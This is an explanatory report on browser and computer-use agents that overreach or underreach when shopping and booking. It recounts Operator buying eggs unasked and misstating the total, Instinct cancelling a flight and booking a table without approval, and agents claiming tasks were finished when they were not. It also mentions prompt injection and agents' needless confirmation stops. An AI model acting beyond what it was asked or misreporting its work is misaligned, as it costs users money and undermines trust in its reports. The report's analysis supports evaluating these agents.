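# Overreach and underreach by computer-use and browser agents in transactions

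## How agents operate websites, and what overreach and underreach mean

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, the mouse and the keyboard, much as a person does. A browser agent does the same inside a web browser. People give these agents tasks in ordinary language (order the groceries, book a table, fill in this form), and the agents carry them out on websites built for human visitors. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early example. Anthropic, Google and several smaller companies have released similar agents.

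An agent with a browser can spend its user's money and write in its user's name, so its errors can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer. An agent overreaches when it does more than the user asked, as when Operator bought a dozen eggs for a journalist who had only wanted to find cheap ones. It underreaches when it does less, stopping at a page it could have got past. Both errors stem from how these agents operate web pages.

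### The working loop

The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality*, described Operator as working in a three-step cycle. The system takes a screenshot, the model reasons in writing about what the screen shows and what it has done so far, and then the model clicks, scrolls or types. This cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the task is finished or the model needs the user.

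*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives an example in which a model must fill in a missing total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file. The model looks at a screenshot, calls a clicking tool with the coordinates 210 and 237, calls a typing tool with "200" and the Enter key, and then calls a tool named "finish". In the firm's actual tests, the models had 17 tools. Fifteen controlled the browser, one ended the task, and one ran several browser actions in a single call, so the model committed to all of them before seeing the result of the first. Most tasks allowed 120 turns. The models received only screenshots, without the document's underlying text or the accessibility tree, which is the structured list of buttons and fields that browsers supply to screen readers.

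Other agents combine several sources of information. ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, had a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command line and direct connections to some services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

The loop handles every click in almost the same way. Sorting a list by price and buying the item at the top use the same tool with different coordinates. The agent can treat the two differently only if the model recognizes the difference from the page or someone builds a check around the loop.

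The model also decides when the work is finished, and it does not judge this very well. Artificial Analysis found that in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. A user who reads only the agent's closing message may therefore not learn that something went wrong.

### One order from search to checkout

Suppose a user types, "Order two packs of size 4 coffee filters, under $15 with delivery." The agent opens a shop, searches, sorts the results and reads a few product pages. It can stop at any of these points without anyone owing anything. It then puts two packs in the basket, which changes what the shop's computers store, but the user can still close the tab and do nothing more.

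At checkout, the agent picks an address and a delivery speed. On some sites, it may also cause small effects outside the browser, such as saving the address to the account or signing the user up for a newsletter by leaving a box ticked. It can still back out at the payment page without placing the order.

The next step, clicking "Place order", creates the obligation. Depending on the shop's terms, the contract forms at that click or when the seller accepts, but in both cases closing the tab no longer undoes the order. The user then has to cancel the order, return the goods or pay for them.

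A consequential action changes something outside the agent's own session. Examples include placing an order like this one, sending a message, and accepting a contract. Some consequential actions are also irreversible, meaning nobody can undo them without spending significant time or money. A shop may cancel an order within the hour, but an email can't be recalled once it is sent.

OpenAI requires approval at about the same point. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, a blogger's copy of Operator's instructions, tells the agent to ask for approval before the last step of any task with "external side effects", such as making purchases or appointments, deleting things or moving files. It also tells the agent not to ask before adding something to a cart. This works well on sites where nothing is binding until the last page. But if a card is already on file, a "Buy now" button on a product page places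 the order in one click, and an agent that expects a checkout page to follow will buy the item before asking for approval.

### Overreach and underreach defined

Two questions settle most cases: did the user's instruction authorise the action, and did the agent take it?

| | The agent did it | The agent did not do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user authorised it** | The task is done | Underreach, if the agent was able to do it |
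| **The user did not authorise it** | Overreach, if it had effects outside the session | Proper restraint |

The conditions in the cells determine whether a behavior counts as overreach or underreach. If the filters are sold out, an agent that stops and reports this has acted correctly, because the task could not be completed as stated. An agent that opens ten irrelevant product pages has wasted time but has not overreached, because nothing outside its session changed.

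A single run can involve both overreach and underreach. An agent that buys size 2 filters when the user authorised a different size has made an unauthorised purchase and failed to make the authorised one.

The hard part is deciding what the user has authorised, because users write one line and leave the rest to common sense. The coffee request plainly covers a delivery charge that keeps the total under $15, but not a monthly subscription at a lower unit price. Reasonable people would disagree about whether it covers creating an account with a shop the user has never dealt with, so an agent will be wrong in someone's view whether or not it creates one.

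A misplaced click is a different fault from overreach or underreach. An agent that aims at "Remove" and hits the button beside it has misjudged a position on the screen, though it may have understood the task correctly. If it hits "Buy now", the user still loses money, and a count of unwanted purchases would include the error, but the fix is more accurate clicking. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) argues for judging agents step by step because an agent that makes keyboard errors needs a different fix from one that misplaces clicks. Its test divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. In the test, even recent models made click mistakes and took actions irrelevant to any subgoal.

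Agents now make few mistakes in operating office software. Five of the models that Artificial Analysis tested lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misread values accounted for 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models it audited. Misreading is the more worrying fault for shopping, because an agent that misreads a price or a delivery date can place the wrong order even if it clicks and types correctly.

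OpenAI's category of model mistakes is broader than overreach. In its system card for a later version of Operator, OpenAI defined them as actions "misaligned with the user's intent", whatever their cause. The errors that Sherwood News reported from OpenAI's testing included an email sent to the wrong person, labels wrongly removed from messages in bulk, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. In each case the user had presumably wanted something of the sort done, whereas an agent that buys something when asked to search takes an action the user did not request.

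In prompt injection, someone plants text in a page or message to make the agent act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* separates this risk from hard-to-reverse mistakes by the model and harmful requests by the user. Overreach, by contrast, involves no attacker; the agent goes too far while carrying out an ordinary request on a legitimate website. Some defences help with both problems. OpenAI expected that requiring approval before consequential actions would also limit the damage from a successful injection.

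### What an open account adds

The coffee request covers one purchase under $15, but an agent signed in to the user's account at a large shop can usually place any number of orders, change the delivery address, message sellers and start or cancel subscriptions. The shop's computers check whether the session is signed in. They don't have access to the user's request, so they can't limit the agent to it.

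OpenAI trained early Operator to hand the browser to the user for logins, payment details and captchas (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors), according to *Introducing Operator* (2025). OpenAI introduced this handover, called takeover, chiefly for privacy. During takeover, the system neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user typed. Takeover was also an accidental check on purchases, because a purchase without a stored card could not go through unless a person took control. Willison noted that in the launch demonstration OpenAI's staff took control to enter the card number themselves.

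A saved card removes that stop, and a lasting login removes the earlier one at sign-in. In ChatGPT agent, cookies persisted according to each site's policy unless the user cleared them, which made repeat visits quicker. In August 2026, OpenAI went further by letting ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, finish jobs on some signed-in sites and keep the session open for later ones, according to release notes quoted by Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes. The model never sees the password. As Foma pointed out, that protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can do in the open session, and the next task may skip the login screen.

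OpenAI promised in the same notes that the agent would ask for confirmation before consequential actions. That confirmation matters more when the card is saved and the user is already logged in, because the agent no longer has to stop for card details or a login.

### Confirmation recall and false alarms

A confirmation is a pause in which the agent states what it is about to do and waits for approval. The agent can fail to ask for one when it should, or ask when there is no need, which is a false alarm. Confirmation recall, the share of required confirmations that the agent asked for, measures the first error. OpenAI has published this figure for Operator and its successors.

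A hypothetical shopping session with ten actions shows how overreach and underreach are connected. For each action, the agent estimates how likely it is that the user's approval is required.

| Proposed action | Approval required? | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for filters | No | 1% |
| Sort by price | No | 1% |
| Open a product page | No | 2% |
| Change the quantity in the basket | No | 25% |
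| Add two packs to the basket | No | 30% |
| Press "Continue", where a ticked box starts a paid membership | Yes | 40% |
| Replace the address stored in the account | Yes | 50% |
| Press "Continue" to reach the delivery page | No | 60% |
| Send the seller a message | Yes | 80% |
| Place the order | Yes | 95% |

Four of the ten require approval. If the agent asks whenever its estimate exceeds 70%, it asks twice, correctly both times, but misses the other two, so recall is 50% with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 45% raises recall to 75% but adds one false alarm, over a harmless "Continue". The threshold has to drop below 40% to catch the paid membership as well. At 20%, recall reaches 100%, but the agent asks seven times and three of those questions are unnecessary.

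The agent has ranked the two "Continue" buttons the wrong way round, and no setting of the bar can correct that. As long as the agent's estimates are imperfect, moving the bar reduces one error but increases the other. This is the main reason measures against overreach tend to produce underreach.

When an agent pauses to ask an unnecessary question, a user who answers at once loses a few seconds. If the user is away, the agent has effectively stopped, and the order stays unfinished. Users are likely to be away during long tasks. In simulations that OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 model took roughly 40 minutes per task on a demanding computer-use test, and few people will watch a browser for that long.

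Better estimates can reduce overreach without increasing underreach, and some evidence suggests that agents' estimates have partly improved. On an internal set of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI recorded a misbehaviour rate of 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also completed more of its ordinary computer-use work, so it did not become safer just by doing less. Neither result measures how often the models ask needless questions. OpenAI also conceded that the extra safety checks around the model sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while for developers using the API, the task stops.

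### From the first releases to late 2026

Anthropic was first, releasing a beta of computer use for its Claude models in autumn 2024. It was a tool for developers, and Willison recalled that users had to run it in a software container on their own hardware. Google followed that December with Project Mariner. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator to American subscribers to its Pro plan, with a browser that ran on OpenAI's own servers. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's model with one derived from its o3 reasoning model, and on 17 July it integrated Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. Anthropic later released Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser.

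The pace of releases picked up in 2026. In February, Perplexity released a system that works on a virtual computer, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, with computer use as a main selling point. By the end of that month, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) described OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer, take on continuing responsibilities and undergo a separate check before they act. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the developer interface, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). In September, however, Forlini judged that computer use was not yet a mainstream part of most people's work.

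The scores from Operator's launch are out of date. Its model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer work, compared with 72.4% for people, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI launches Operator, an AI agent that can operate your computer*. On OSWorld-Verified, the current version of that test, Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026 and the leading system reached 90.2%, according to official results that the agent maker Yutori reproduces in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. In December, Artificial Analysis stopped using its office benchmark to rank the best models because three of them had scored 98%.

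These figures measure whether the agent completed the task. They are only indirect evidence about overreach, because a grader that checks for the requested result can miss an extra one. In the spreadsheet example, the grader partly guards against this by confirming that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. A shopping test would need a similar check that the account has one new order and no other changes.

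High scores have not ended underreach either. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and of models marking tasks complete too soon. OpenAI replied that some of those reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and acknowledged that it could still improve the user experience.

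## Purchases made when only a search was asked for

If a user asks an agent to find something and the agent buys it, there is little doubt that it exceeded the instruction. In the best-documented case, from February 2025, an agent bought eggs with the card of journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who described the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

### The egg order, step by step

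Fowler typed "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave Operator his address. Operator needed to be signed in to grocery delivery services to search them, so Fowler supplied the logins. He later admitted he had not thought about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. It then clicked around without sending him any messages, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

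Operator had ordered a dozen large white eggs for $13.19 and added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees and a 25-cent bag fee brought the total to $31.43. Operator declined an Instacart membership but never asked whether to place the order. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees.

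The eggs arrived, and he mentions no refund in his article. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other missed confirmations, though those may have involved actions that users wanted.

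Fowler's account is the only source for the wording of the request and the order of events. The NZ Herald reprinted his article, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, which dates the purchase to 7 February, relies on that article alone, so neither independently confirms his account. OpenAI's admission is independent confirmation, because the company had good reason to dispute the story if it could.

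### What had to go wrong together

At least four things had to coincide for the purchase to happen: Operator went from comparing prices to placing an order, the account had a saved card, the checkout required little input, and the order went through without the required confirmation.

The move from comparing to ordering is the hardest to explain. It may have happened partly because finding a delivered price takes an agent most of the way through an order. Shops often show the full fees only at checkout, after the customer has signed in, given an address and filled a basket. Fowler had supplied the address and the logins, and had said that Operator could add eggs to a basket. Each step made sense for a comparison, but a buyer would have taken the same steps, so by then the latest screenshot and Operator's record of its steps would both have looked much like a purchase in progress.

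Operator may instead have mistaken the button for one that led to another page with the final price. It did misread a page that same week, when it told Fowler that Comcast had an internet plan for $13 a month. The page showed a plan costing $13 less than his current one. The tip and the priority fee count against this explanation because they are useful only to someone placing an order, although shops sometimes select such extras in advance. OpenAI's statement to Fowler did not settle the question.

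Operator did not turn every search into a transaction. In the Comcast task, Fowler asked it to go into his account and look for a cheaper plan, and it found one without changing his existing plan. Fowler was following that task closely, though, and questioned the price as soon as he saw it.

Because the card was saved, Operator didn't have to hand control to Fowler to enter the card number, which is when he would have found out what it was doing. He needed to provide the login for the search, and that login also let Operator pay. Few shops let customers sign in to browse without also being able to buy. A user can delete the saved card first, but will have to enter it again for the next real order.

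The card and address were already available, so Operator could check out without needing Fowler to fill in any forms. The whole job took less than ten minutes. OpenAI required users to supervise Operator on highly sensitive sites such as banks, but on Instacart it kept working unsupervised after Fowler had left.

OpenAI required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, including purchases the user had asked for, so it should have paused even if it had misread Fowler's request as an order to buy. Asking him to confirm the eggs and the price would have given him enough information to say no, even with the wrong total.

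Confirmations protect users less when the agent tends to skip them in the same cases where it makes other mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an agent wrongly heads for a purchase in 1 of every 100 searches and fails to request 1 in 10 of the confirmations it should. If the two errors are independent, 1 search in 1,000 ends in an unwanted order. But an agent that has misread a checkout page may also fail to see that the page calls for a confirmation. If it misses half the confirmations in those cases, 1 search in 200 ends in an unwanted order. The problem applies to any product in which the same model both chooses the action and decides whether to ask about it.

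### Later reports about Instinct

Most of the later reports with an identifiable user concern Instinct, an invite-only assistant that spread quickly among investors and start-up founders in late summer 2026. Its maker is Spear Street Technology, a start-up led by the researcher Noah Shinn, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* that the company had raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation by the end of September. Users text Instinct and can connect it to their credit card, email and password manager.

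Yuechen Zhao, a partner at the venture firm Informed Ventures, asked Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com. Yang reports in *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* that the agent told Zhao it could fill out the booking form for him, and that he found the experience unsettling. Unlike a purchase, an offer costs the user nothing and can be refused, and it is a reasonable way for an agent that has found a suitable room to ask what to do next. But the offer also shows how quickly a search request can lead to a transaction, even when the agent stops to ask.

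Two other users complained on X that Instinct had not stopped, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). One of them, jasonoliver, had asked for the cancellation terms on a flight, and Instinct reportedly cancelled it before showing what that would cost.

The flight cancellation closely resembles the egg order, although it was not a purchase. An airline may show the exact cost of cancelling only after the customer starts to cancel, just as a grocery service may show the full delivery fees only at checkout. In both cases, the information the user wants is a click or two away from an action the user did not request. A person who only wants the terms knows to read the page and leave. The flight case may be more serious, since a traveller who still needs to go may have to buy another ticket at a higher price. It is unclear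 what the user lost or whether the airline restored the booking.

The other user, a man in Los Angeles with the handle daniel_li02, said that Instinct had booked a restaurant table without his authorisation and that he had to pay a $200 fee. Direct Message News calls this a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in its text. A cancellation fee would mean he found out about the booking in time to cancel it, whereas with a no-show fee he may have learned of it only from the charge. It is also unclear what he had originally asked Instinct to do, so this is weaker evidence than the flight case that a search turned into a transaction. Instinct also phones businesses, so it may not have made the booking through a website.

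Both cases rest on the users' own posts. It is unclear whether either man got his money back or whether Spear Street responded to their complaints. The AI Downside reported in August that the company had responded to earlier criticism by telling The Wall Street Journal it was taking testers' concerns seriously. Those concerns were about an unapproved email and the storage of users' data. The company's answer was much less specific than the one OpenAI gave Fowler, and it was not an admission that Instinct made purchases or cancellations without permission.

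Some reports contain even less detail. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, mentions unauthorised credit card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw and attributes them to excessive permissions. Its AI-generated summary identifies no buyer and gives no amount. The entry justifies looking for further cases, but readers cannot tell whether the users had asked for a search, a different purchase or nothing at all.

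Users can try to prevent such errors by giving stricter instructions. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Instinct sent an email before Bhatia had approved the final text, so he told it always to ask his permission. An instruction to "compare prices but do not order anything" would make a request like Fowler's unambiguous, but it would not help an agent that mistakes the order button for a link to the final price. Users also cannot be expected to think of every exclusion, a point that Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* made about a man who had only asked for a gym class.

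### Why these cases do not give a rate

The egg purchase is well supported, and that one case is enough to show that a commercial agent could spend real money without asking when the user had only requested a search. The reports about Instinct are less firmly established, but they make it more likely that the problem continued after Operator. None of these cases can be used to estimate how likely a new user is to have the same problem.

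Direct Message News went further, writing that Instinct's failures "are not edge cases." It cited a handful of public complaints but didn't say how many tasks Instinct had handled. By December 2026, millions of people were using AI agents, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026). If users gave agents a million search requests in a week, there would be ten unwanted purchases at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a thousand at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A few public complaints are consistent with either rate, because most people who lose $30 do not write about it and complaints about fashionable products spread more widely than others.

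Fowler's week of testing does not help much in estimating how often agents make unrequested purchases. His article mentions about eight tasks, one of which ended in such a purchase. Even if those eight had been a random sample of what people ask agents to do, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.3% to 53%. They were not, and the purchase was one of the reasons the article attracted attention.

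Incident databases have a similar limitation. If an event has the same causes, harms and AI system as one already reported, the AI Incident Database records it as a "variant" of the first case and does not list it separately. Operator could buy unwanted eggs for a hundred more people without changing the number of incidents. This is a sensible way to catalogue kinds of failure, but it makes the number of entries a poor guide to how often each kind occurs.

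Shops cannot easily count these purchases either. Recognising an order like Fowler's as a mistake requires comparing it with what the user typed, and the company behind the agent holds that text. According to Fortune (2026), a retailer may also recognise which company provides an agent without being able to identify the particular agent. The agent's maker is best placed to count these purchases, at least when the agent runs on the maker's own servers, because it can see both the request and the clicks.

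OpenAI's published figures do not measure how often a search ends in an order. Confirmation recall covers both actions that users requested and actions they did not. The misbehaviour rate for GPT-6 Astra is a poor guide to ordinary price comparisons, because OpenAI chose the test tasks to provoke errors.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving an agent several hundred search requests in shop accounts with saved cards and counting the orders, using copies of real shops so that nobody is charged. If the agent placed no orders in 300 independent searches, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of unrequested purchases on such tasks was below about 1%. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 searches without an order, and the result would apply only to shops and requests like those in the test.

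## Substituted products, sellers, prices and quantities

An agent with clear permission to buy can still make a substitution, which is an order whose product, seller, price or quantity differs from what the user requested. Substitutions are harder to judge than the purchase of Fowler's eggs, which he hadn't requested, because the user wanted to order something and might have welcomed some departures from the exact request.

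### An order as a list of conditions

Suppose a user types, "Get me two one-litre cartons of Millbrook oat milk, under $5 each, delivered today." (Millbrook is an invented brand.) The user has specified the product, brand, carton size, quantity, maximum price and delivery day, but not the seller, flavour or maximum delivery fee.

The price and the delivery day are limits, so a $4 carton or an early delivery satisfies them. The size and the number are exact, so buying one carton or three would break the instruction. The brand is harder to classify. People name a brand because they are avoiding an allergen, because they like the taste, or because it was the first one they thought of, and the agent can rarely tell which from one line of text. The agent should treat the brand as strict unless it knows the user would accept another, since a user who would take any oat milk could have left the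 brand out.

Now suppose the shop has run out of single one-litre Millbrook cartons but has other offers.

| Offer | Condition it breaks | Do the user's words permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapped pair of one-litre Millbrook cartons for $9, today | None | Yes |
| One two-litre Millbrook carton for $8, today | Size and number, and the price if "each" means each carton | No, ask |
| Six one-litre Millbrook cartons for $24, today | Number | No, ask |
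| Two one-litre cartons of another brand at $4 each, today | Brand | No, ask |
| Two one-litre Millbrook cartons from a third-party seller at $4.80 each, free delivery today | None | Yes |
| The same cartons from that seller, with a $7 delivery fee | Perhaps the price | Unclear, ask |
| The same cartons from that seller, arriving on Thursday | Delivery day | No, ask |

The six-pack is the easiest of these to get wrong. The user authorised less than $10 of oat milk and the six-pack costs $24, but an agent that checks only the unit price may accept it because each carton costs $4.

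The user's wording allows a third-party seller, although many people would want to know about it because the seller may have its own rules on returns. With the $7 fee, the two cartons cost $16.60, or $8.30 each delivered. The agent can't tell from the request whether the user meant the shelf price or the full cost.

If the user is away and no permitted offer is available, the agent should stop and tell the user, as with the sold-out coffee filters.

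### How orders drift from the request

Agents make many substitutions without apparently deciding to. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at Ohio State University and Apple, agents ran errands on a simulated phone for a fictional user. One task was to reorder the user's insulated tumbler, which was cream, though the user would also have accepted black. The agent correctly worked out the colour from past orders, and it noticed that cream might be out of stock and that the page had "Rose Quartz" selected. It then tapped "Buy Now" to see what would happen, and placed the order. Its closing message said that it had reordered the tumbler but did not mention its colour.

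Stating a fallback does not always help, because the agent can lose track of it. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a customer exchanging a keyboard who wanted coloured backlighting or, failing that, none. The coloured version was out of stock. A plain agent tried to order it anyway, got an error, retried, and could then forget the fallback and choose a white backlight. An agent that kept a running record of the customer's wishes offered the version with no backlight, stated its price and asked whether to go ahead.

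Sold-out items give the agent a visible reason to stop. When Ning and colleagues made the preferred option unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. They were much less alert to values a page filled in for them. One agent booked a restaurant table for two because the app suggested it, although the user wanted a table for three. Another accepted an app's default flight dates without considering that the user might care about them.

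Default units can cause the same trouble. Winstand's *I read the r/openclaw garlic thread so you don’t have to* retells a Reddit story about an agent that had bought groceries successfully for about three months and then ordered two kilograms of garlic. Winstand thinks the user wanted two heads and the shop's page counted in kilograms. If so, the order matched the requested number, and a check on the number alone would have passed. The evidence is weak because the source is a vendor's blog post and the cause is a guess, but the mechanism is plausible.

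Other conditions disappear between the search box and the checkout. *SkillRL* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, lists several such shopping errors:

- The agent leaves the size or the price cap out of its search.
- It presses "Buy Now" before choosing a required option.
- It selects a size or colour and fails to notice that the price has changed.

The last of these would catch an agent that checked the oat milk at $4.80, switched from the sweetened to the unsweetened version and did not look at the price again. The agent therefore has to compare the whole list of conditions with the final order page after it has made every selection, even if it has already checked each condition once.

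Minimum orders and fees can make a user's conditions harder to meet. If the shop delivers only orders above $20, an agent with less than $10 of oat milk can buy more cartons, add other groceries or go to another shop. Only going to another shop keeps to the request, and it may bring new fees, as it did when Operator left Mercato, which had a $20 minimum, for Instacart. Sometimes the agent cannot find out the fee. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a test of merchants' websites, opens with an agent that has read everything a page shows about a stay and still cannot tell whether it fits the budget. A more careful agent would do no better, because the merchant has not provided the necessary information.

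A price cap can even push an agent towards the wrong kind of purchase. Suppose the shop sells Millbrook at $5.20 a carton, or $4.70 with a monthly subscription, and has already selected the subscription as the cheaper option. Only the subscription satisfies "under $5 each". An agent that treats the cap as strict and the one-off purchase as an unstated detail will sign the user up, although the user asked for two cartons and would probably rather pay the extra dollar. (Pages that preselect extras to mislead the buyer raise further problems, which belong with the acceptance of terms.)

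### What agents choose when the request leaves room

Most requests don't specify every detail, and a sold-out product leaves the agent to pick a replacement. Several experiments have examined what agents prefer when they make these choices.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot of the whole grid and put one product in the basket. For each of eight categories of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, altered the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because the positions and labels were random, product quality could not explain any consistent effect they had on the agent's choices.

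When the prompt did set a condition, such as a budget, colour or brand, the newest models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) made almost no errors. So in 2025 agents could already find a product on a single page that met a single condition. But the mock shop had no product pages, delivery fees or checkout, and those are where the oat milk order would be most likely to go wrong.

Without such a condition, layout strongly influenced which product the models chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often when the same product was in the second or third column of the top row. All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored"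 label lowered it slightly. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect of position persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list.

Agents also missed small savings. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. The prompts in that test did not mention price, so these failures are less serious than they would be if the user had asked for "the cheapest". Still, a user who asks only for oat milk may pay more than necessary because of where the shop put a carton on the page.

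Microsoft's researchers looked at a market with agents on both sides. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had customers' agents search for simulated restaurants and contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items plus one or two other features, such as outdoor seating, and the scoring was all or nothing:

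*U = V × F − P*

Here *V* is what a complete match is worth to the customer, *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a complete match is worth $40, so buying one for $22 leaves the customer $18 better off. A $15 meal at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating leaves the customer $15 worse off. The formula counts a near miss as worthless, even if the customer would have been happy to eat indoors.

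GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they had only the three best-matching businesses to consider. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with a longer list of results. Going from three results to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning.

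Much of the trouble may come from agents settling too early. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and seldom took the third. If the offers are equally good, this does the customer no harm. With the oat milk, though, an agent could accept another brand because that offer arrived before an offer of the right one.

Later work suggests that some of these tendencies persist, though the evidence on current models is limited. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much extra an agent would pay because of a sentence in a product listing. They showed models two matched products, added a line such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset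 them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. The 113,472 trials used mostly older models, with GPT-4o as the reference.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, on pictures of shop shelves. When the prompt asked for a product without mentioning price, the models could read the price tags almost perfectly but based their choices on the product. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash became about as sensitive to price as human buyers, and GPT-6 Luna became even more sensitive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a 1% higher price reduced a product's share of choices by roughly 2.7%, compared with an average of 2.6% in published studies of brand sales.

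This differs from Allouah and colleagues' 2025 finding that models responded to price without being told to economise. The two tests used different models, displays and prompts, any of which could explain the difference. Either way, a user who cares about cost should state a limit, such as "under $5 each", because the agent might not otherwise apply one.

### Orders placed and conditions met

A record that an order went through does not show that it was the right order, so researchers have developed stricter scores.

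*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) measures success in two ways. "Goal achievement" requires the basket to hold at least the requested quantity of each product, while "exact-cart success" requires it to hold only the requested products, in exactly the requested quantities. The paper also reports precision, the share of the basket that the user requested, and recall, the share of the request that reached the basket.

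The six-pack of Millbrook puts six cartons in the basket when the user wanted two. Counted in cartons, recall is 2/2, or 100%, and the order counts as goal achievement. Precision is 2/6, or 33%, and exact-cart success is zero. A test that reported only recall and goal achievement would score the order as perfect despite the four unwanted cartons. None of the four measures covers the delivery day or the fee.

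Exact matching can have the opposite weakness, rejecting harmless differences. *EgoUseBench* (2026) addresses this by converting between package sizes that its designers have registered as equivalent, so a wrapped pair of cartons could count as two single cartons, but it allows no extra items. It also does not penalize an agent that puts the wrong item in the basket and corrects it before finishing. This is reasonable for a basket but would be too lenient for a "Buy now" button.

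The two tests below show how far a score for part of the job can differ from a score for all of it.

| Test | Agent | Part of the job | Everything required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% of required operations done | 47.7% of tasks |
| Ning and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% of required operations done | 39.2% of tasks |
| Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench* | GPT-5.5 | 86.3% of baskets within budget | 61.2% of tasks |
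| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.1% of baskets within budget | 49.5% of tasks |

Ning and colleagues gave agents 130 deliberately incomplete requests across 26 apps, covering shopping, travel, restaurants and other errands. An "operation" was an action such as making a reservation, regardless of the restaurant or time. For full success, the agent also had to get every personal detail right, either by working it out from the user's history or by asking.

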